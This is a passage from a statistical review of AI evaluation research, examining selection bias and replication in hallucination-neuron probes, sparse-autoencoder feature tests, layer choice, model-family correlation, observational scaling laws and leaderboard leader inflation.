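Gao and colleagues found their H-neurons with a penalised regression. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web questions). Like Gao and colleagues, they kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong. The regression then retained between two and nine neurons in each setting.

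The table gives the results for Gemma. The last three columns concern the identity of the neurons. (For TriviaQA, those columns come from a repeat run that retained ten neurons and had an AUC of 0.82.)

| Questions | AUC on held-out data | Neurons with a close substitute | Overlap between resampled lists | Neurons also near the top under another penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
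| BioASQ | 0.97 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 0.63 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The prediction held up in the replication. Cavus and colleagues say their margins over chance exceed those in the original paper on two of the three collections, but they compare AUC with accuracy. The replication also looks sound on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and correct answers, which allows a closer comparison. Their balanced accuracy was 21, 42 and 13 points above chance, against margins of roughly 15, 15 and 11 points in the original, which used other models.

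The claim that these particular neurons carry the signal held up much less well. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression had dropped. The highest of 348,000 correlations is biased upward by selection, but with 500 examples and roughly normal activations, chance alone would produce a maximum of only about 0.2.

Such substitutes make the choice of neuron arbitrary because of how the penalty works. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and the regression needs a total weight of 1 on it. The penalty in these searches, called L1, adds up the absolute weights, so a weight of 1 on one neuron costs the same as one half on each:

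$$|1| + |0| = |\tfrac12| + |\tfrac12| = 1$$

Small chance differences between the two neurons then determine which one stays. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of one half add only $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, so the regression spreads the weight over both neurons. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2 and made equally long lists of the top-ranked neurons, few of the original neurons were on them.

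They also refitted the L1 regression on five random resamples of the training data. The overlap in the table is the number of neurons two lists share, divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. For two lists of ten, 0.47 means about six in common. The resamples share many examples, so lists from entirely new questions would probably overlap less.

No neuron appeared in the Gemma lists for all three collections. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, far more than random lists would. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, but the signal still carried over, since a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ.

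Thresholds transferred less well. The same probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 on BioASQ. The BioASQ probe had an AUC of 0.65 on NQ-Open and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than giving every answer the same label.

#### Switching the neurons off

Cavus and colleagues also conclude that the neurons, as a group, influence the model's answers. On TriviaQA, Gemma answered 49.6% of questions correctly with no neurons switched off and 47.2% with the selected neurons switched off, a statistically significant drop. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with no intervention, not with switching off random ones.

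Intervening on the selected neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while intervening on random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a change twice as large.

If the selected neurons caused hallucinations, we would also expect accuracy to rise when they were turned off, but it fell. This may be partly because the search kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any associated with correct answers. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy. The experiment is consistent with the group having some influence, but it is weak evidence that the influence is specific to hallucination.

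### How well do random neurons do?

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared selected neurons with random ones as a control in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and ranked them by how much their average contribution differed between questions the model went on to get right and questions it got wrong. The ranking used 8,000 examples of simple facts. They then trained one probe on the several thousand highest-ranked neurons, and others on equally large sets chosen differently. They calculated the AUCs on examples not used for ranking or training.

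| Neurons in the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The ranking had some value, since the lowest-ranked neurons predicted almost nothing. But each neuron was scored separately, so many of the top-ranked neurons probably carried the same information, whereas a random set is more varied.

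Selection helped more when the sets were small. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the selected neurons never beat the random average for Qwen, and beat it only in sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama. The paper also cites a study of medical models in which a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

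These comparisons are fair to both sides, because the researchers chose the neurons on one dataset and tested them on two others. They also report that at least one set of selected neurons beat a standard probe on the model's last layer in all six combinations of model and dataset. This claim is less secure, because they tried many set sizes at four depths, so the best result was chosen by its score on the test data, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions.

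A probe can therefore still predict hallucinations on new data even if repeating the search would select different neurons. Which of many interchangeable neurons it uses matters a great deal to someone who wants to edit the model or explain how it hallucinates, because removing one neuron may leave dozens of others that carry the same signal. It doesn't matter for flagging doubtful answers, so a high AUC on new data supports that use. Editing or explaining the model also requires evidence that the same neurons are selected again and that random neurons don't predict as well.

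### Knockoffs: making each feature compete with a copy

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a p-value for every feature. This is hard to get when thousands of overlapping features might each stand in for another. *Model-X knockoffs* avoid p-values by giving every feature a synthetic competitor. The method works as follows:

1. Make a copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The copies must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
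2. Fit one regression that includes all the originals and all the copies.
3. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of the copy's coefficient from the size of the original's: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
4. Keep every feature whose $W_j$ is at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target false discovery rate. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones are above $t$. The extra 1 makes the guarantee hold in small samples, but with a 10% target it also prevents the method from reporting a list of fewer than ten features.

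For normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the copies are

$$\tilde X = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^{\top}, \qquad L L^{\top} = 2S - S\,\Sigma^{-1}S$$

where $U$ is fresh random noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix. The copies then have the same covariances as the originals, except that the covariance between a feature and its own copy is lower by the matching entry of $S$. Larger entries make the copies easier to tell from the originals, which gives the test more power.

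Strong correlations limit how large those entries can be. If two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version of the method, which uses one value throughout $S$, can't set that value above 0.2. Each copy then has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, so even a useful feature often won't clearly beat its copy. Because all features share the same value, one such pair weakens the test for every feature. Groups of interchangeable neurons like those Cavus and colleagues found would be a hard case for this method.

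*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to test which features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Enkhbayar first narrowed 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation. This step introduces no selection bias because it doesn't use the sentiment labels. With 4,096 sentences and a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed.

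The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed. This means at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower. That imbalance is good evidence that most of the 129 carry some information about sentiment.

Some of the paper's other evidence is much weaker. Enkhbayar reports a large standardised difference (1.79) between the $W_j$ of the features that passed and those that didn't, but $W_j$ also determined which features passed. Selecting the top 129 of 512 draws of pure normal noise would give a standardised difference of about 2.7. The reported accuracy of 77.4% comes from the training sentences. The regression had 1,024 columns, counting the copies, or one for every four sentences. Freedman and colleagues considered variable selection risky at that ratio.

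Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a real feature can fail the test if its effect is weak or if another feature carries the same information. The paper treats features with strongly negative $W_j$ as misleading, but the method assumes that useless features produce such values by chance.

The 10% guarantee is only approximate here as well, because the normally distributed copies can't fully match the original features. Autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs, and one of the ten strongest was active on only 5% of sentences, whereas the copies are almost never exactly zero. Remeasuring the 129 features on other sentences from the same collection would be a simple check on the list.

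### Do features do what their names suggest?

Researchers often name an autoencoder feature after the text that activates it most. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests such names on data not used to choose them. It trained autoencoders on two layers of each of two small Pythia models, using 60% of the data for training, 20% to name the features and 20% to test the names.

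Each feature was named after the next token (word or piece of a word) that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A name counted as acceptable if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule was tested on 16 fake features, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features. All 16 failed, but that doesn't necessarily show that the rule is reliable.

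The next test removed a feature's contribution from the model's computation. If the feature's name is right, this should worsen the model's predictions of the named token more than its predictions elsewhere. The candidates were the 150 features with the strongest over-representation in each layer, 600 in total, of which 405 had enough data for the test. Of those 405, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different names. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points.

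Selection bias hasn't inflated the 45%, but that figure may not apply to all 600 features. The test left out 191 of them because their tokens were too rare in the final part of the data, and high ratios based on few occurrences are the most likely to be due to luck.

The other 55% may still be named correctly. The researchers tried the removal test on directions built to affect the named token. In the larger model, the test often gave the wrong result for these directions, so failing it there is weak evidence that a feature is misnamed. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them, and 40% of the real features passed. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

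Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why even unlimited ordinary data may not settle what a feature does. A model's output is a function of its activations, but prompts show the function's value only for the activation patterns they produce, and those patterns may vary in only some directions. Adding a linear term that is zero on every observed pattern would leave every correlation, significance test and probe the same, but it could change the effect of pushing the activations in an unobserved direction by any amount. More prompts help only if they vary the activations in that direction.

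Researchers with access to a model's internals can directly calculate its sensitivity in any direction. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, in four combinations of model and autoencoder. Where removing a feature had any effect, the calculated sensitivity predicted the sign of that effect in 91–97% of cases. A probe did so in 17–35% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it predicts no change for features that are inactive at the one position it uses.

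### Choosing the best layer

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much bias results from choosing among a model's layers. The risk seems much lower than when choosing among neurons, because a model may have only a few dozen layers.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, examined six models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They trained probes at each layer, then compared choosing the best layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Across 36 comparisons, choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of them, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because it was chosen on the test data.

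The average hides large differences between the three benchmarks. The third column below shows the inflation expected if a model had 12 equally good layers with independent errors and every EEG segment were an independent observation.

| Benchmark | Test segments | Expected inflation | Average inflation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
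| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

Sample size seems to explain most of the pattern. The APAVA segments come from only four people and so provide far fewer than 159 independent observations, which may be why the inflation there is higher than expected. Some of that inflation may also reflect a real difference between layers, because the separate data were about as scarce as the test data and could have led to the choice of a worse layer.

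Choosing a layer causes little bias when one layer is clearly better. On Lee2019, an early layer of one model beat its output layer by 0.20, and both ways of choosing led to the same layer. An untrained copy of that model showed nearly the same advantage (0.18), so the lead came from the network's design rather than from training. Without the untrained copy, Jeon and colleagues would have missed this however they had chosen the layer.

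Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found almost no selection bias in language-model probes that predict whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is correct. They used nested cross-validation, making their choices on one part of the data and measuring the result on another. This gave an AUC of 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.910 under ordinary cross-validation. For GPT-2-Large, the nested figure was higher, at 0.788 against 0.761.

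This comparison doesn't directly test the choice of layer. The appendix describes a search over the number of dimensions in the probe, but the ordinary scores come from a probe fixed at eight dimensions, not from the best probe in that search. Comparing the nested result with the best ordinary score would be a stricter test. With five dimensions, Qwen2-7B scored 0.916 and GPT-2-Large 0.786, which puts the bias at about 0.01 for Qwen2-7B and zero for GPT-2-Large. The bias could be slightly larger if another number of dimensions scored higher.

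We would expect a bias this small. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with correct and incorrect answers, so an AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.007. Even if we picked the best of ten equally good and independent options, its measured AUC would be only about 0.012 too high.

The options are also far from independent, since a probe with five dimensions uses much of the same information as one with eight. Neighbouring layers probably overlap in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC rises from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 halfway through and falls to 0.87 at the last. Only the layers near the middle have a realistic chance of being selected, and they likely share most of their errors.

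High scores can limit the bias too, because an AUC can't exceed 1 and its standard error shrinks as it approaches 1. With 159 independent segments, the standard error falls from about 0.03 at an AUC of 0.85 to under 0.02 at 0.95. But this limits the bias only if all the competing layers score that high. One model's best layer on APAVA had a test AUC of 0.989, while the layer chosen on separate data scored 0.181 lower.

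### When the questions change

A probe can be almost free of selection bias and still fail on a different kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one question set and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The drop in AUC is many times larger than the bias of about 0.01 from choosing the number of dimensions, and no random split of TruthfulQA could have revealed it.

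Training one probe on several question sets together brought the AUC back to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. So the models contain usable information about correctness on each set, but a probe trained on one set doesn't reliably pick out the part it shares with the others. Cavus and colleagues trained probes on one of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and tested them on another, and these probes lost less performance, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.87. All three sets ask for short factual answers, which may have made the transfer easier.

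The advantage of looking inside a model can also depend on the test questions. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier based on Qwen2-7B's activations had an AUC of 0.93, while asking the model whether an answer was true gave 0.48. On three other question sets, the two methods were within about 3 points, and asking the model was slightly better on one of them. A researcher who tested only on TruthfulQA would greatly overestimate the benefit of internal features, even if they used separate data to choose the classifier and measure its performance.

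Cho and colleagues trained and tested their main probes on answers from the datasets, not on text the models wrote. A developer who wants to monitor a chatbot's own answers would therefore need to retest the probe on those answers, with a threshold fixed beforehand.

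## Do predictors built from whole models' scores and designs hold up?

Some researchers look for the traits that make a whole model capable, so each of their data points is a model. They often have only a hundred or so, and many of those are closely related, because developers usually release models in *families* that share a design and training data but differ in size. Llama 2, for example, was released in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models in a family tend to be good and bad at the same things, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated models would.

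### How family resemblance lowers the sample size

Suppose 80 models come from 20 families of four. After a regression has accounted for model size, each score still differs from the predicted one by some error. If the errors of two siblings have correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of a family of $k$ models has variance $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. Comparing the families that have a certain feature with those that lack it is therefore only as precise as the same comparison with

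$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the 80 models count as about 26. The true standard errors are about 1.8 times as large as the usual formula suggests. By the earlier rule of thumb of one candidate for every four observations, a search becomes risky at about 6 attributes instead of 20.

This calculation applies to features that a whole family shares, such as the mix of training text. But models in the same family differ in size, so they provide separate evidence about the effect of size.

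Family resemblance also makes a random split misleading. Suppose the evaluator puts two models from each family in the discovery sample and the other two in the validation sample. With $\rho = 0.7$, a family's average error in either sample has a shared part with variance 0.7 and a separate part with variance 0.15, taking $\sigma^2$ as 1. The errors in the two samples then have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.15} \approx 0.82$$

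and the validation estimate keeps that share of the original inflation. A useless feature that seemed to add 5 points to benchmark scores in the discovery sample would still seem to add about 4 points in the validation sample. If the evaluator held out whole families instead, it would add nothing on average.

Splitting by release date is also a harder test than a random split, because most of the newest models come from families with few older members. But training methods change over time, so a predictor that was correct for older models may fail on newer ones, and a date split can't distinguish this distribution shift from selection bias.

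Linguists have the same problem, since related languages resemble each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by giving each language two components, one shared with its family and one of its own, and estimating correlations separately for each. For example, the family-level correlation between where a language puts its affixes and where it puts its adpositions (prepositions or postpositions) has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.86, so the link isn't merely a result of counting related languages many times. Researchers could add a family component to regressions on AI models in the same way.

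### Design features as predictors

Liu and colleagues' study of 92 open models illustrates how hard it is to measure the effect of a design choice. Their list of candidate features, which they describe as very large, included documented design choices and features of text that each model wrote with no prompt. They used the text features to estimate what each model had been trained on. For each benchmark, they fitted a regression made of many small decision trees. They divided the models into three parts and predicted the scores in each part from the other two.

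The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for some of the benchmarks. The first column of errors comes from guessing the median score every time.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Model size and amount of data | With selected features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
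| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples given) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Model size and amount of data account for most of the improvement over guessing on most of these benchmarks. The other features reduced the remaining error by about 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

That further reduction is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues chose the features by their effect on the average error for held-out models, and then reported the same kind of average for the same 92 models. Their inner round of cross-validation chose the settings of the regression, not the features. They also repeated the final comparison with 50 random seeds and got p-values as low as $10^{-22}$. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but every repeat used the same models, so the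 p-values don't show how well the features would do on others.

Second, Liu and colleagues describe no step that keeps models from the same family in the same part of the split. With 80 models in families of four, a random three-way split leaves over 95% of held-out models with at least one sibling in the training data. Details such as the number of layers and the share of web text could identify a model's family, which would help a tree-based regression predict a score close to its siblings'. Some models are near-twins, because Liu and colleagues count a model separately if its developer trained it on a deduplicated version of the same text. The improvement on Lambada seems too large to be only luck, but much of it could come from identifying families.

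#### Which features need confirmation?

Two of the patterns have some independent support from experiments in which Liu and colleagues trained new 460-million-parameter models, varying only the mix of text. The results suggested that about 8% code is best for natural-language tasks alone, and that 15–25% is a reasonable compromise if the model also has to write code. They also mostly supported the finding that more web text goes with worse results on TruthfulQA, although by one measure a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%. This design avoids both family resemblance and the problem that developers change many things at once. But the test models were much smaller than the largest model in the database, which has 110 billion parameters, and had completed only a tenth of their planned training, so the best proportions could be different at full scale.

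The architectural features have had no such test. After a correction for publication bias, the estimated benefits are about 1.5 percentage points for rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), 2.3 for RMSNorm (a way of rescaling a layer's values) and 3.4, with more uncertainty, for grouped-query attention (a way of saving memory). The correction assumes that noisier estimates are more inflated, and extrapolates to an estimate with no noise. For each feature, it uses only about six benchmarks, all run on the same models. Popular designs also change over time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so these features may partly indicate how recent a model is.

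I would be even more cautious about the link between question words and capability. Models that produce more question words when they write freely do better on ARC Challenge and on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Liu and colleagues noticed frequent question words in recent models trained on synthetic data, such as the Phi and SmolLM families. If those two families drive the result, the effective sample size could be as small as two.

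### Observational scaling laws

Another approach is to use a model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict how it will do on other tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The models are now old, but the researchers tested their predictions unusually thoroughly.

They first combined eight benchmark scores into *principal components*. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. They then predicted accuracy on a new task from a model's three components, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$:

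$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Within a family, the components rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power, which is why benchmark scores predicted other abilities better than computing power did.

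This design leaves less room for selection bias than a search through design features. The components depend only on the standard benchmarks, so a component can't be kept because it happens to match the new task. Each curve also has only four fitted numbers, and most of the curves were fitted to 47 models. But the 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters and almost any sensible test would rank them in much the same order. Among models of similar strength, the first component would probably account for much less.

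#### Choosing the components and the cut-off

Ruan and colleagues kept three components partly because they covered 97% of the variation and partly because they gave the best predictions in most of the experiments. The second reason means the test results influenced the choice. The resulting bias should be small because they compared only four options, which overlap heavily (the three-component version includes everything in the two-component version). Even if the four options were independent and equally good, the best would look only about one standard error better than it is.

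They fitted the curves on the weaker models and tested them on the stronger ones. The usual cut-off was the computing power used to train the smallest Llama 2 model, which left 30 models for testing. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value, because many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores and prediction was trivial. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors. They made both changes after seeing the data, but the changes made the test harder, and with the original cut-off the components still predicted better than computing power. In a wider check that varied the cut-off in eight set-ups, three components gave lower overall error in seven.

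The cut-off doesn't separate model families. Going by the study's figures for computing power, 17 of the 30 test models belong to the same family as at least one of the 47 models used for fitting. Another four are CodeLlama models, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further. This overlap matters less for benchmark scores than for design features, because models of different sizes in the same family have different scores. But the split still mostly tests whether predictions hold for bigger models, rather than for new kinds of model.

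Their test on AI agents was much smaller. They held out the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks and predicted those models' results. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the first benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the second. The predictions were close, but they covered only one or two models per benchmark. When they held out a fifth of the models on the first benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low.

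Ruan and colleagues also concluded that programming ability is important for agents. HumanEval, the programming test, had a large weight for both agent benchmarks (2.6 and 3.4). The other weights were less stable. MMLU's was 2.3 for the first benchmark and −0.1 for the second, and GSM8K's was −0.4 and 2.3. The agreement on programming is encouraging, but 17 of the 27 models in this part of the study descend from Llama or Llama 2, so the two benchmarks don't provide fully independent evidence.

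#### Results on newer models

The best evidence for the method comes from predictions made in advance. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit these models. The formulas accurately predicted performance on tasks that others had called "emergent", meaning that ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Their predictions for mathematics problems were reasonable, though somewhat off when models had to answer without reasoning step by step. However, many of the new models were successors to old families, and a curve that has levelled off near 100% will be roughly right for almost any strong model.

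A later study supports the first component more than the others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined how the best scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, rise with computing power. The upper limit for the first component rose clearly, but the limits for the second and third were almost flat. This doesn't directly contradict Ruan and colleagues, who measured trends within model families and also found weaker ones for the later components. The newer results suggest that forecasts should rely mainly on the first component, and that labels such as "reasoning" and "programming" for the other two need testing on new models.

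Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, used a date split and found almost no shrinkage. They gave GPT-5 a written description of a benchmark and asked it to predict the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Its average error was 14.7 points for results published in 2023–2024 and 14.8 for results published in 2025, after its training data ended. The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.62. We would expect little selection bias, because nobody had searched the older results for the best predictors. The study also differs from the other two in testing predictions for old models on new benchmarks.

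### The leader's score

A benchmark score is itself a predictor of what a model can do elsewhere, and the score that people quote most is the leader's, which is a selected one. The earlier estimate from *SOTA or Luck?*, that selection adds 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, came from a method called the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, with replacement. For SWE-bench Verified, each sample has 268 tasks, compared with 500 in the benchmark.
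2. Rank all the models on this sample and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because chance errors are smaller with 500 tasks.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. That works badly when several models are nearly equal, because it treats the chance gaps between them in the original data as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so nearly equal models change rank more often, as they would on a new set of tasks. Every model is scored on the same sampled tasks, so the method also accounts for errors the models share.

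The researchers checked the correction by choosing the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of a whole one, so the 2.38 points overstate the problem for published scores. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the leader's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in the leader's score fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction can remove the average effect of luck but doesn't account for how lucky a particular leader was.

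Leaderboards with large test sets or clear leaders have little inflation to correct. The table shows eight of the 14 benchmarks, and its last column gives the number of top models that the method couldn't clearly separate.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation (points) | Models in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.1 | 5 |
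| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.1 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 |

Tau2 Telecom has only 114 tasks, but its leader was well ahead, with a score of 98%. AlpacaEval 2 has the most models, and its leader's score is inflated by only half a point. So having many competitors isn't enough to make a leader's score unreliable, which agrees with the Kaggle results.

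Dividing a benchmark into categories bases each score on fewer tasks, which increases the inflation. LiveBench's pooled score has almost no inflation, but picking the best of the same 81 models in coding, language or instruction following inflates the winner's score by 1.1, 1.9 or 3.9 points, respectively. People choosing a model for one purpose often look at these category scores.

#### The leader as a baseline

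The leader's inflated score also biases comparisons with it. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) studied *routing*, sending each question to whichever of several models is most likely to answer it correctly. Researchers often estimate how much routing could help by subtracting the best single model's accuracy from that of a hypothetical perfect router, which succeeds whenever at least one model does. If they pick the best model using the same questions, its measured accuracy will tend to be too high, so the estimated benefit of routing will tend to be too low.

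Even when the bias is in the cautious direction, the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about which model is best. Shihab and colleagues calculated intervals for the perfect router and for each of eight models, wide enough that all of them should contain the true values at once in 95% of samples. On 300 ARC Challenge questions, the perfect router's estimated benefit was 9.7 points, with a usual interval of 6.6 to 13.6 and a corrected interval of 1.6 to 18.1. The corrected intervals were above zero on all four benchmarks, but in an earlier pilot with four models and 150 questions, only one was.

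Real routers did much worse than the perfect one. The best of them beat the best single model by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correcting for the choice among 11 options (eight of which used one model every time), Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out a true gain of zero on any benchmark, so luck in choosing the best router could explain the gains. The correction is deliberately cautious, though, and the gains may still be real.

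### Variants that never appear on the leaderboard

*SOTA or Luck?* treats each listed model as a single attempt. A provider may have privately tested many versions and submitted only the best one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before a release. (Providers can also tune the prompt on a benchmark's own questions, a problem that the SIREN protocol in the next section deals with.)

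How much this inflates a score depends on how similar the versions are. If all 27 are equally good and their errors have correlation $\rho_w$, the highest score will be too high by about $2.0\sqrt{1-\rho_w}$ standard errors. With a standard error of 1 point, that is 0.6 points if the correlation is 0.90 and 1.5 points if it is 0.46.

Those two correlations come from the same five models. Yang and Chen looked at fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model and found a correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled the answers to every question. But the score they were interested in gives equal weight to GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MMLU (14,042). GSM8K accounts for 91% of the chance error in that score, and the versions had a correlation of only 0.40 on it, so the correlation for the combined score was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects, not its individual questions, as the random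 sample. The size of the bias therefore depends on whether a new version of the benchmark would cover new subjects or only ask new questions about the same ones.

Outsiders can't observe the number of hidden versions or their correlation, so Yang and Chen reversed the question and asked how many hidden versions a claim could survive. Suppose a provider's $k$ versions are all exactly as good as a competitor's model. If each score has variance 1, the chance that the best version leads by more than $m$ is

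$$1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-g}{s}\right)^{k} f(g)\,dg, \qquad s = \sqrt{1-\rho_w}$$

where $g$ is the part of the error that all $k$ leads share, including the luck of the competitor's model, $f$ is the bell curve that this part follows, and $s$ is the typical size of each version's own error. For a given published lead, they find the largest $k$ that keeps this probability at or below 5%. They repeat this for different values of $\rho_w$, which has to be the lowest correlation between any two versions, because a single unusual version gives the provider another real chance of a lucky score. With plausible correlations, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

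They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the leads were statistically significant, even with no correction for hidden versions, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours on a list of almost 400 models will nearly always be close, so the result is little evidence about larger gaps. Hidden selection is usually a secondary problem in comparisons this close, because chance alone could explain the lead.

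The top model on that leaderboard was one of the three exceptions, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain significant if the provider had tried up to 13 versions with a correlation of at least 0.42, or up to 17 with a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27 versions, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. None of the families that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores had a minimum correlation as high as 0.85. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors, enough to remain significant with 27 versions, whatever their correlation.

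Nobody knows whether the providers on these leaderboards tested hidden versions, and the calculation doesn't cover a provider that keeps making new versions in response to its scores. Leaderboard operators could ask providers to declare how many versions they tried, but the answers would be hard to check. Scoring each submitted model on questions its provider hasn't seen would remove this bias without anyone having to know how many versions the provider tried.

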